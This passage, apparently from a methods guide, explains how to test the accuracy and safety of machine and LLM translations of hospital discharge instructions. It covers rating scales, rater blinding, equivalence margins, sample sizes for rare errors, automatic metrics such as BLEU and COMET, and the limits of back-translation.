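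The formula also assumes that the translation is accurate. The evidence on accuracy varies with the language, the software and the scoring method. Martos and colleagues found that machine translations of discharge instructions scored below professional ones on average, while Anyaegbuna and colleagues obtained high automatic scores from newer models. Whether a translation is good enough also depends on the alternative, which for many patients is an English sheet or a clinician's unchecked Google Translate output. Those alternatives lower the standard a translation has to meet, but a patient who gets an English sheet will at least know to ask her bilingual daughter what it says, and she may not ask if she gets a fluent mistranslation.

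### Matching documents to gaps

It makes sense to start with outcomes closely tied to the document, such as whether a patient can say which tablets to stop, and to treat changes in blood sugar or hospital stays as later and less certain effects. Some outcomes that seem obvious, such as return visits, are also ambiguous. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety*, a scoping review, describes studies in which families with LEP returned to the emergency department within 72 hours more often than others, and one that found no such link. A translated list of warning signs could reduce needless returns while prompting other parents to come back sooner, as they should, so the total number of returns might not change.

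Counting patients' questions after discharge has the same problem. Khoong and colleagues note that in their earlier work, patients who preferred a language other than English raised more issues after going home than English speakers did, but about as many urgent ones. Fewer questions could mean that patients understood the sheet, or that they didn't realize they had misunderstood it.

The details of each document matter too. The professional translators who reviewed texts for Wu and colleagues wanted medicine names left in English so that patients could identify them at the pharmacy. At the Mayo Clinic, patients with language barriers were less likely to attend a follow-up clinic after intensive care, according to *Language Barriers and Other Determinants of Post–Intensive Care Unit Follow-Up*. An appointment notice needs a phone number that someone answers in the patient's language, so that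 the patient can call to change the date.

| Gap | Document that might narrow it | What to measure first | What to measure later | What the document can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor blood sugar control and missed diabetes medicines | Medication list with each drug's purpose, dose and changes | Whether the patient can show what to take, when, and what to stop | Prescriptions collected; HbA1c after three months or more | Cost of medicines; a doctor's reluctance to adjust treatment |
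| Poor asthma control and more emergency visits | Asthma action plan | Whether the patient or parent chooses the right step for a described attack | Asthma control score; emergency visits | Smoke, mold and other triggers at home |
| Fewer outpatient visits and missed follow-up | Appointment notice with date, place, what to bring and whom to call | Whether the patient can state the time, place and reason | Attendance at that appointment | Lack of insurance, transport or time off work |
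| Harm after going home | Warning signs, each with the action to take | Whether the patient can name the signs and say where to go | Time from first symptom to seeking help; preventable harm, judged by reviewers who don't know the patient's language | Errors made during the hospital stay |
| Lack of insurance | Application form and renewal notice | Whether the patient completes the form correctly | Coverage six months later | Immigration rules that exclude the applicant |

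## Designing a test of translation quality and safety

A translated medication list helps only if it has the right medicines and doses. To test how reliably a system produces an accurate list, an evaluator has to choose documents, languages, a comparison, a scoring method, raters and a sample size. Any of these choices can make the system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Choosing the documents

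Standard leaflets are the easiest documents to test. HealthDay (2024) describes a study by Ryan Brewster and colleagues that used 20 standardized discharge instructions for childhood conditions. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* covered only two leaflets, on care after circumcision and on undescended testicles. Editors have usually removed typing errors and odd abbreviations from such texts. An LLM may also have seen a public leaflet and its official translation during training, in which case the test partly measures memory.

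Other researchers write their own instructions, which avoids privacy problems and lets them control the difficulty. In the study by Wu and colleagues, an emergency physician wrote four sets of instructions, each 65 to 109 words long and adapted from real ones, and the rest of the team refined them. Refining probably removes some of the writing faults that cause software to mistranslate.

Elaine Khoong's team ran 100 real sets of emergency department instructions through Google Translate. According to Carroll's 2019 Reuters Health report on the study, most of the mistranslations came from typing or grammar errors in the English that a person would have easily read past. Ordinary clinical shorthand also caused errors. In one case, an instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine, meaning to stop taking it for now, was translated as an instruction to keep taking it.

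How researchers choose real documents also affects the result. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) used 53 randomly selected instructions and kept their spelling and grammar errors. A random sample lets an evaluator estimate how often translation errors occur in a hospital's ordinary work, though this one excluded instructions shorter than 100 words. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025), Brewster, Tse and colleagues instead picked 20 free-text instructions to cover summaries of the hospital stay, warning signs and medicines. That guarantees variety, but the error rate in a handpicked set isn't the rate patients would encounter. An evaluator can use a random sample to estimate the error rate and a separate batch of risky documents, such as steroid tapering schedules, to look for weaknesses.

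Some hospitals may clean up a messy English note with one prompt and translate it with another, as *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) suggests. Raters should then compare the translation with the clinician's original note, because the cleaning step could change an instruction to "hold" a drug into "keep taking" it.

The test documents should also be new to whoever wrote the prompt. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, 2026) describes refining a prompt on batches of 10 to 20 real instructions before testing it on 100. If the same documents appear in both stages, the prompt may contain fixes for those particular texts, which would make the score too high.

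### Languages, comparison and model version

Each language needs its own sample, because results in one don't reliably predict results in another. Brewster and colleagues chose six languages that differ in script, grammar and the amount of digital text available. They had classed Bengali as underrepresented online, but it did better than that would suggest, and Chinese did worse than they expected. Volunteers told Taira and colleagues that Farsi differs between Iran, Afghanistan and Tajikistan, so an evaluator needs raters who speak the same variety of a language as the hospital's patients.

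Researchers usually compare a machine translation with a professional translation of the same text. Wu and colleagues compared three products only with one another, which can show which is best but not whether any is good enough. Carreras Tartak's team used a fixed passing score instead of a comparison. A professional comparison is valuable partly because professionals also make mistakes, and a reader who saw only the machine's error rate might assume that a human translator would have made none. Raters in a study by Martos and colleagues found clinically significant errors (ones that could affect a patient's health by changing what the patient does) in 7 to 20 percent of professionally translated sections, depending on the language.

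Standards can slip if evaluators compare each new system with the last one that passed, as Axelsson (2025) warns in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. Each system could be slightly worse than the one before and still pass, so a later system could be much worse than professional translators.

Many patients now get an English sheet that is perfectly accurate but that they can't read, so accuracy scores can't show whether a translation would be better. An evaluator would have to measure what patients understand from the sheet and from the translation.

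The evaluator also needs to record the model version, the date it was run and the full prompt, as Brewster and colleagues did for ChatGPT-4o, which they ran on December 1, 2024. They kept only the first output for each text. An LLM's output can vary from run to run, so translating some documents several times would show whether a serious error appears every time or only occasionally. Brewster and colleagues' paper came out almost a year after they ran the model, and OpenAI had released newer models by then. A hospital that keeps its test documents and scoring guide can repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes.

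### Scoring a translation

Most of these studies use a set of five-point scales from Khanna and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of an online translation tool when applied to patient educational material*. Researchers in machine translation already used fluency and adequacy, and Khanna's team added a new scale for potential harm. Chen, Acosta and Barry (2017), in *Machine or Human?*, set out a version that later studies adapted:

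| Score | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect, like a newspaper | 100% of the information | Same as the original | No effect on care |
| 4 | Excellent, few grammatical errors | 75% | Almost the same | Unclear effect on care |
| 3 | Good, several errors but understandable | 50% | Partly the same | Delays necessary care |
| 2 | Marginal, several errors | 25% | Misleading information added or left out | Impairs care |
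| 1 | None, not understandable | 0% | Totally different | Dangerous |

The severity scale is easy to misread because a high score is good. Meaning is scored on its own scale because a translation can keep most of the information and still mislead. Khanna and colleagues give the example of "twice a day" becoming "once every two days".

The example in the table is an invented instruction for the parents of a five-month-old. The right-hand columns show the translation put back into English and one reasonable set of scores.

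| English source | Translation | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give 2.5 mL of acetaminophen every 6 hours if he has a fever. | Give 25 mL of acetaminophen every 6 hours if he has a fever. | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Do not give ibuprofen. | (missing) | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Make sure he gets plenty of rest. | Assure yourself that he obtains much repose. | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
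| Bring him back if he has trouble breathing. | Bring him back if he has trouble breathing. | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The sentence with the tenfold dose error gets the highest fluency score, while the harmless sentence about rest gets the lowest. The averages are 4.3 for fluency, 3.8 for adequacy, 3.5 for meaning and 3.3 for severity, or 3.7 overall. A clumsy but safe translation that scored 2, 4, 4 and 5 on these scales would also average about 3.7. Wu and colleagues averaged the four scales this way for their main comparison, though they also counted harmful errors separately. For safety, the whole document should get the severity score of its worst sentence, which is 1 here.

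Studies commonly count a severity score of 3 or below as a serious error. In examples published by Martos and colleagues, raters gave a 1 when "nasogastric tube" became "test tube" in a feeding instruction, and a 2 when "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". They gave a 4, above the cutoff, when "lethargy" became "excessive sleeping".

Another method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), has raters mark each error and classify its type and seriousness. A formula then turns the errors into a score, often out of 100. This takes longer but shows what needs fixing. *Fluent but not fail-safe* (2026), a study of translated radiology reports, uses separate categories for omissions, additions, abbreviations, and numbers, units or dates. An evaluator of discharge instructions could usefully add one for medicine names. (Automatic scores are faster, but researchers still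 have to check them against human ratings.)

### Choosing and blinding the raters

A linguist comparing both texts should catch all three errors in the invented example. A clinician would immediately recognize 25 mL as a dangerous dose for a baby. A parent who sees just the translation would probably notice only the odd sentence about repose, because the wrong number looks normal and they can't tell that a sentence is missing.

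Brewster and colleagues recruited 12 linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers, with six to eight raters per language. Everyone scored meaning, severity and overall quality, but only the linguists scored fluency and adequacy.

The choice of raters can change the result. In the 2011 study, three bilingual research assistants found errors in 39 percent of Google's sentences and 22 percent of the professional ones. When a professional interpreter graded the same sentences, the figures were 50 and 13 percent, which widened the gap between machine and human translation from 17 to 37 percentage points.

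Taira and colleagues wanted to know what ordinary readers would understand, so they excluded health workers and linguists. Volunteers read each translated phrase and explained it aloud in English, and a clinician then judged how harmful any misunderstanding would be. The error rates for Spanish and Chinese were close to those professional translators found in Khoong's study, but the two studies used different texts. The volunteers had lived in the United States for an average of about 23 years and could read English, so they may have guessed the meaning of phrases that would confuse a recent arrival.

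Raters should not know which translation came from the machine. Brewster and colleagues hid the source and shuffled the order. Chen and colleagues, who tested a speech app, even converted the human translators' recordings into a machine voice. But they labeled every machine translation "version 1" and every human one "version 2", so a rater who recognized the source of one translation could work out the source of all the others. Asking raters to guess the source is a good way to check whether it was hidden. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy*, raters often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

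Martos and colleagues had the same person score both versions of each instruction, though not consecutively. That way, a strict rater marks down both versions and the comparison stays fair. But each section had only one rater, so the final scores can't show how closely two raters would have agreed.

Researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly:

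ICC = variation between texts ÷ (variation between texts + variation between raters and random error)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that raters agree perfectly. Brewster and colleagues found ICCs from 0.50 for Arabic to 0.77 for Armenian. The Armenian ICC may be higher because ChatGPT's Armenian translations were much worse than the human ones, and a wide spread in quality raises the ICC even if the raters disagree just as much.

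In the 2011 study, raters agreed more on fluency (0.70) than on severity (0.48) or meaning (0.42), the scales that matter most for safety. It therefore makes sense to have at least two people score every document for severity and to send disagreements to a clinician.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

A small study can easily miss a large difference between machine and professional translation, so finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that the machine is as good as a professional. Many papers draw that conclusion anyway after comparing average scores. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial whose investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They declared two treatments equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

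Translation studies can have the same problem. In the 2011 study, three people rated 30 sentences translated by Google and 15 translated by professionals. They found serious errors in 4 percent of Google's sentences and 2 percent of the professional ones (P = 0.61). Even if every rating counted as independent, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 4 percentage points in Google's favor to 8 points against it.

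Before running an equivalence test, researchers set a margin, the largest difference they will accept between two methods. The methods count as equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides. According to *Through the looking glass*, a guide to these tests, researchers typically use a 90 percent interval. In a non-inferiority test, they check only whether the new method could be worse by more than the margin.

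Martos and colleagues set a margin of 0.2 points on the five-point scales. Three of their Spanish results show how the two approaches differ:

| Scale | Professional minus machine (95% interval) | Ordinary significance test | Non-inferiority test, margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.14) | No significant difference | Non-inferior |
| Meaning | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20) | No significant difference | Inconclusive |
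| Fluency | 0.38 (0.23 to 0.53) | Machine significantly worse | Inferior |

Martos and colleagues counted any interval that reached 0.2 as evidence of inferiority, so they judged the machine translation inferior on meaning. In Axelsson's framework that result is inconclusive, because the interval also includes zero.

A difference can also be statistically significant and too small to matter. *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with professionals on the 100-point MQM scale, with an equivalence margin of 5 points either way. The difference was 1.6 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 2.5. The interval is within the margin, so the translations were equivalent by that standard. It also excludes zero, so the difference was statistically significant, although the abstract reports "no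 significant difference".

The choice of margin can decide the result. The 2026 emergency department study allowed a difference of 0.5 points, and *Evaluating LingualAI*, a test of spoken translation, allowed 0.3. A machine that scored 0.3 points below professionals, with an interval of 0.2 to 0.4, would pass with a margin of 0.5 but fail with a margin of 0.3. Axelsson recommends asking how large a disadvantage would be enough to reject the new method, and explaining the answer in the paper.

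A non-inferiority margin on the average score protects poorly against rare, dangerous errors. A document that drops from harmless (5) to dangerous (1) loses 4 points on the severity scale. If that happened to 5 percent of documents and the rest scored the same, the average would fall by only 0.2 points. With a margin of 0.5, a large enough study could find machine translation non-inferior even if nearly one in eight translations were dangerous.

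An evaluator should therefore set a separate margin for the rate of serious errors, but this takes many more documents. Suppose both methods make serious errors in 2 percent of documents. A study would need roughly 770 documents per method to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the machine's rate is no more than 2 percentage points higher.

### Rare errors and sample size

A translation system may make serious errors even if a sample of its work contains none. If *p* is the proportion of documents with a serious error, the chance that *n* documents are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a rate of 3 percent, the chance of 100 clean documents is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, 100 clean documents therefore rule out rates above about 3 percent but not lower ones. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of documents, so ruling out a rate of 0.5 percent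 takes about 600 clean documents (3/0.005).

Carreras Tartak's study is almost exactly this case. Reviewers flagged only one of its 100 Spanish translations, over the term for "concussion", and then decided that the term was an acceptable regional variant. That is a very good result, but a hospital that translates 10,000 discharge sheets a year could still have up to 300 with serious errors. Wu and colleagues found no harmful errors in 12 ChatGPT-4 translations, four in each of three languages. The same calculation allows a harmful error rate of up to 22 percent.

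If raters find one serious error, the test needs many more documents. With one error in 100 documents, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 4.7 percent, and ruling out a rate of 0.5 percent would take about 950 documents with no more than one error. These figures also assume that raters catch every serious error. If they catch only 80 percent and find none in 100 documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7 percent.

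### Sentences and whole documents

Many studies report accuracy by sentence, but patients receive whole documents, which are more likely to contain an error. If 98 percent of sentences are right and errors are independent, a 20-sentence document has about a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) of having no errors. For 95 percent of such documents to have no errors, about 99.7 percent of sentences would have to be right.

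Real errors are not fully independent. A badly typed note may produce several errors, and the software may mistranslate the same abbreviation each time. If errors cluster, more documents will be error-free than the formula predicts. In the Spanish machine translations that Martos and colleagues tested, 10 of 148 sections (7 percent) and 8 of 34 complete instructions (23.5 percent) had a clinically significant error. If the errors were independent, about 26 percent of complete instructions would be expected to have one, so there was little clustering.

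Sections from the same document may still resemble one another, for instance because one clinician wrote them all, so treating 148 sections as independent evidence can produce intervals that are too narrow. Khanna and colleagues used a method that accounts for repeated ratings of the same sentence, and an evaluator should also account for sentences that come from the same document.

The denominator of a percentage is also worth checking. In Khoong's study, 53 of 647 Spanish sentences were inaccurate, and 15 of those were potentially harmful. Kurtzman, writing for the University of California, described the harmful ones as 2 percent of the inaccurate translations, but they were 2 percent of all sentences and 28 percent of the inaccurate ones. If each was in a different set of instructions, 15 of the 100 patients would have received a potentially harmful sentence. In *Evaluation of the accuracy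 and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues report results for both sentences and full instruction sets, which avoids this confusion.

### Spotting design faults in a paper

| Fault | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The documents were easier than real ones | "Standardized" or "representative" texts, or typing errors corrected before translation |
| The researchers tuned the prompt on the test documents | Several rounds of prompt revision but no separate test set |
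| Nobody can repeat the test | A product name such as "ChatGPT" with no version, date or full prompt |
| One strict or lenient rater determined a language's score | As many raters as languages, and no measure of agreement |
| Raters could identify the machine | Fixed labels or a fixed order, and no check on whether raters could guess |
| A good average hides dangerous errors | One score per system, with no count of documents containing a serious error |
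| The claim of equivalence has no proper test behind it | "Comparable" or "similar" in the abstract, but no margin in the methods |
| The researchers may have picked the margin after seeing the scores | No protocol dated before the scoring began |
| The sample is too small for a safety claim | "No harmful errors" in a few dozen documents |

Unsupported claims of equivalence were once common in medical research. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s, of which 67 percent claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. Only 23 percent used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

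Running many tests creates the opposite problem of finding differences that aren't real. Brewster and colleagues planned two comparisons on five scales in six languages, or 60 in all. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would be significant even if no real differences existed. The team reduced this risk by running an overall test before each pair of comparisons but made no further correction, so a single marginal result in one language deserves some caution.

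It also helps to compare the abstract with the results. In the 2011 study, the abstract gives Google 4.2 for adequacy and 4.5 for meaning, but the results table reverses the two scores. Wu and colleagues give two different P values, 0.01 and below 0.001, for what appears to be the same comparison of ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate in Albanian.

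## Automatic scores and back-translation

Brewster and colleagues needed 42 raters to judge translations into six languages. Most hospitals couldn't find that many, and for some languages they would struggle to find two. Automatic scoring avoids this problem by using software to compare a translation with another text. It takes seconds, so researchers can score hundreds of translations in languages they don't speak. But these scores mostly measure how similar the two texts are, and a translation can closely resemble a correct one while telling the patient to do the opposite.

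### Counting shared words

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is the best-known score. It counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a reference, usually a professional translation of the same text:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of the translation's single words that also appear in the reference, *p*₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP is a brevity penalty, which keeps a system from scoring well by translating only the easy parts. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if the translation is shorter, where *r* and *c* are the numbers of words in the reference and the translation. The score runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

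Suppose the reference is "Take one tablet with food every morning." The example is in English so that the counts are easy to check.

| Sequences also found in the reference | "Do not take one tablet with food every morning" | "Every morning take one tablet with a meal" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 7 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| Two words | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| Three words | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Four words | 4 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
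| BLEU (0 to 100) | 73 | 41 |

The dangerous sentence scores far higher than the correct paraphrase because it repeats the whole reference and adds only two words. Omissions can also have little effect on the score. If a translation was identical to a 100-word reference except that it left out a ten-word warning at the end, every word sequence in it would match, and the brevity penalty would lower its score only to 89.

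Li and colleagues point out that scores of this kind penalize a missing medicine name no more than a missing filler word. Two related scores, chrF and METEOR, match words less strictly but give no extra weight to a dose. The chrF score compares short runs of characters, which helps in languages where words change their endings, and METEOR gives credit for synonyms.

A BLEU score also depends on who wrote the reference. In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored 34 translations of two invented palliative care documents, a simple summary for a patient and a complex letter between clinicians. Chinese scores were lower for the letter than for the summary (0.25 versus 0.52 for Google's Gemma model), while some Arabic scores were higher. The researchers suggest that longer sentences help software handle Arabic grammar. But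 the translation agency had used AI tools to draft the Arabic reference, which a human translator then revised, while it said people had translated the Chinese and Vietnamese references from scratch. A reference that began as machine output will probably share more wording with other machine translations, whatever their quality.

*Using AI to Translate and Simplify Spanish Orthopedic Medical Text* (Andalib, Spina and colleagues, 2025) measured translation quality only with BLEU. On 78 leaflets, Google Translate scored higher than GPT-4 did with any of four prompts. The researchers concluded that Google Translate was more accurate and recommended using it to translate the text and GPT-4 to simplify it. Nobody rated the translations, so the higher scores may only mean that Google Translate's wording was closer to that of the professional translation.

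### Comparing meaning

Newer scores can treat "food" and "a meal" as near matches in meaning. They use embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes for a word or text. Words and texts that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Software compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | What it compares | Usual scale | What it can miss |
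|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Words and phrases in the translation and a reference | 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 | Correct paraphrases; reversed instructions |
| BERTScore | Each word's embedding with the closest match in the reference | About 0 to 1 | A few wrong words among many right ones |
| LaBSE | One embedding for each whole text, in the same or different languages | About 0 to 1 | Details such as a dose or a "not" |
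| COMET | The source, the translation and a reference, using a network trained on human ratings | About 0 to 1 | Errors unlike those in its training data |

BERTScore matches each word in the translation with the most similar word in the reference, and vice versa, then averages the similarities in each direction and combines the two averages. Suppose the reference is "Take one tablet with food every morning" and the translation is "Do not take one tablet with food every morning". All seven reference words appear in the translation. If those matches have a similarity of 0.98, because context changes the embeddings slightly, and the closest matches for "do" and "not" have a similarity of 0.6, the sentence would score about 0.94. In a sheet of 243 words, the median length in the Seattle study, the same two extra words would lower the score only from 0.98 to 0.978.

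LaBSE (language-agnostic BERT sentence embedding) condenses a text into one embedding. Its developers trained it to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. "Take with food" and "do not take with food" are also likely to get similar embeddings, because they share a subject and nearly all their words.

COMET uses a small network trained to predict the ratings that people gave earlier translations. Its inputs are embeddings of the source, the translation and the reference, though some versions need no reference. In principle, COMET could learn that a missing "not" matters more than an awkward phrase, but most of its training ratings come from news and other general text.

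In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024), Zouhar, Ding and colleagues tested whether that training carries over to medicine. They collected about 25,000 expert ratings of translated biomedical abstracts. COMET was still the best score on these texts, but its lead over simple word-matching scores shrank. In one experiment, its agreement with the experts on individual segments, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.287, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. If we ignore ties, COMET and the experts agreed on which of two translations was better about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training COMET on 6,000 biomedical ratings raised this only to about 66 percent. *COMET-poly* (2025) reports that a standard model given this kind of extra training did poorly on other texts.

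### Back-translation

Back-translation means putting a translated text back into its original language and comparing the result with the source. A doctor who doesn't read Vietnamese can check a Vietnamese translation this way, and software can score how similar the two English texts are with BLEU or LaBSE.

Back-translation can miss a mistranslation. Suppose a doctor writes "Hold your lisinopril", meaning that the patient should pause the medicine. Google Translate got this use of "hold" wrong in Khoong's study. A word-for-word Spanish version, "Sostenga su lisinopril", means she should keep it in her hand, but translated back into English, it matches the original exactly. A correct Spanish version might come back as "Stop taking your lisinopril for now" and score much lower. Translating back can also introduce an error that isn't in the patient's copy, or turn clumsy Spanish into smooth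 English.

Back-translation is central to a study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, published in March 2026. They tested four LLMs available in late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model translated 22 English documents into eight languages, producing 704 translations. Eleven documents were vaccine information sheets from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the other eleven were American Cancer Society leaflets. The researchers chose documents that already had professional translations in all eight languages. Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese were the high-resource languages, Korean and Arabic were medium-resource, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole were low-resource.

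They then made five checks. First, each model translated its own output back into English in a separate session, without access to the original. Each model also back-translated the professional versions as a benchmark. Second, they compared the LLM translations directly with the professional ones.

| Model | LaBSE, own translation back in English | LaBSE, professional translation back in English | BLEU, own | BLEU, professional | COMET, compared with professional translation |
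|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.987 | 0.942 | 68.7 | 54.7 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.957 | 0.940 | 64.3 | 55.8 | 0.871 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.940 | 0.934 | 54.9 | 43.9 | 0.872 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.921 | 0.928 | 61.5 | 48.3 | 0.876 |

The researchers treat a LaBSE score above 0.90 as high preservation of meaning and a difference of 0.05 as meaningful. All four models scored above 0.90, and Claude scored significantly higher than the rest. When compared with the professional translations, however, the models scored nearly the same, and Gemini, which was last on LaBSE, led slightly on COMET, so a hospital's choice of model could depend on which score it used.

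The professional translations scored lower than three of the four models on LaBSE and lower than all four on BLEU, by 8.5 to 14 points. The paper doesn't claim that most of these models are better than professional translators, as the scores would imply if back-translation measured quality. A more likely explanation is that LLMs stay closer to the English sentence structure, which makes the original wording easier to recover. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, compared automatic scores with human judgments and found that the scores tended to favor literal translations. Some of the professional translations may have followed an earlier edition of a leaflet, which would also lower their scores.

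### The authors' replies to objections

A model might make an error when translating and undo it when back-translating. To test for this, Anyaegbuna and colleagues had different models do the back-translation and compared 1,550 matched pairs. The average LaBSE score changed by only −0.0009. Claude's translations had the largest drop, from 0.987 to 0.976, which is still above the professional benchmark. This is good evidence that the scores weren't inflated by models reversing their own errors. The test doesn't rule out overly literal translations, because any competent model would turn "Sostenga su lisinopril" back into "Hold your lisinopril".

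The fourth check compared the four models' translations of each document with one another, without back-translation. The average LaBSE score across 1,047 comparisons was 0.946. The researchers argue that because four companies trained the models independently, a model that made systematic errors would stand out. This works for errors that only one model makes, but all four learned from large amounts of web text and could easily have picked up the same wrong term from it. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that the models may perform alike because of shared training approaches and similar designs.

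The last of the five checks measured how many English words were left untranslated. Tagalog medical writing uses many English terms, and a translation that kept them would be easy to turn back into English. Of the 213 English medical terms the researchers searched for, the Tagalog translations kept 68 percent, compared with 24 percent in Haitian Creole and 21 percent in Spanish. In the two low-resource languages combined, keeping more English terms had almost no correlation with the LaBSE score (+0.018).

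That figure combines opposite results. In Haitian Creole the correlation was −0.380, so translations with more English tended to score lower. In Tagalog, where the concern arose, it was +0.189 and not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Untranslated English therefore doesn't explain the Haitian Creole scores, but it may have raised the Tagalog scores slightly.

To check whether the models had memorized these public leaflets, the researchers shuffled the sentences in ten documents and had the models translate them again, expecting that a model relying on memory would do worse. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and language, the scores didn't change significantly. Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6 percent and Gemini's rose by 3 percent. These results make it unlikely that the models were reproducing whole documents from memory, but a model that had memorized individual sentences and their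 translations could still reproduce them in any order.

Comparing an English document with a copy whose sentences had been shuffled gave a LaBSE score of 0.81. The researchers take this to mean that the score responds to changes in structure. But shuffling leaves every dose and warning in the text, and it lowered the score far more than translating the document into another language and back did.

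### Whether quality holds across languages

The paper concludes that LLMs reliably preserve medical meaning in both high- and low-resource languages. Its own checks disagree about this.

| Check | High-resource | Low-resource | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation by the same model (LaBSE) | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.066 |
| Back-translation by a different model (LaBSE) | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.084 |
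| Similarity to professional translation (COMET) | 0.879 | 0.837 | Below 0.001 |
| Agreement between models (LaBSE) | 0.945 | 0.937 | Below 0.001, across all three resource levels |

The low-resource languages did slightly better on back-translation. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish equivalence and that the study may have been too small to detect a slight gap, although one of their headings refers to "equivalent fidelity".

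Sample size is probably not the main problem. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.05 and we treat the translations as independent, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.004 to 0.012. That is well within the 0.05 difference that the researchers consider meaningful, so the scores would probably pass an equivalence test. Patients in the two groups could still be getting translations of different quality, because the test would compare only the LaBSE scores of back-translated leaflets.

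The COMET gap could mean that the low-resource translations are worse, but it is weak evidence too. The researchers suggest that professional conventions are better established in languages such as Spanish, which gives LLMs more examples to follow. They also report less word overlap with professional translations in low-resource languages, but the BLEU scores in their table average 40.5 for those languages and 38.3 for the high-resource ones. Chinese, at 15.5, pulls the high-resource average down. The researchers attribute the Chinese score to the way characters correspond to English words, but BLEU compares two Chinese texts here. A likelier cause seems to be how the software split Chinese, which is written without spaces, into words.

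COMET may also be less reliable in low-resource languages. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, a report on a yearly contest between scoring methods, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that current methods agreed poorly with human judgments in these languages. An evaluator therefore can't tell how much of a gap in COMET scores comes from the translations and how much from the scoring method.

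Only people who read the language can settle this question, and none rated these translations. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), health professionals rated medical texts in Tetun, a low-resource language of Timor-Leste. For medical accuracy, they gave human translations an average of 4.53 out of 5 and LLM translations 4.18. The result may not apply to Haitian Creole or to texts other than medical questions and answers, but it is a reason not to assume that LLMs match human translators in every language.

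Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They say embedding scores may miss invented doses and reversed instructions, and they call for bilingual clinicians to review a random sample. They also state that their data can't justify relaxing the federal requirement for human review of critical documents.

### Scores compared with clinicians' judgments

A 2026 study at the University of Colorado used discharge instructions instead of public leaflets. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes how William Mundo and colleagues scored LLM translations into Spanish in two ways. Software calculated three word-matching scores (BLEU, ROUGE and NIST, which gives more weight to informative words) and embedding similarity. Clinicians marked errors using the MQM categories and judged whether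 each error could change what a patient did.

The automatic scores were often high where clinicians found problems. They frequently did not reflect wrong medication instructions, missing return precautions, or errors in negation or urgency. In one example, a translation that changed "take with food" to "do not take with food" could still score acceptably. The researchers warn that general-purpose embeddings may barely distinguish "daily" from "twice daily", or "mild discomfort" from "severe pain".

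The university's announcement is good evidence that scores miss dangerous errors in real clinical text. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it doesn't give the number of instructions or the size of the disagreement.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports a small earlier experiment. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real discharge instructions into Chinese, deliberately including some that were likely to cause trouble. Three bilingual physicians judged that nine of the translations carried at least a moderate clinical risk. A version of COMET that needs no reference translation then sorted all 28 into three grades. It gave the best grade to two of the nine risky translations, the middle grade to five and the worst grade to only two.

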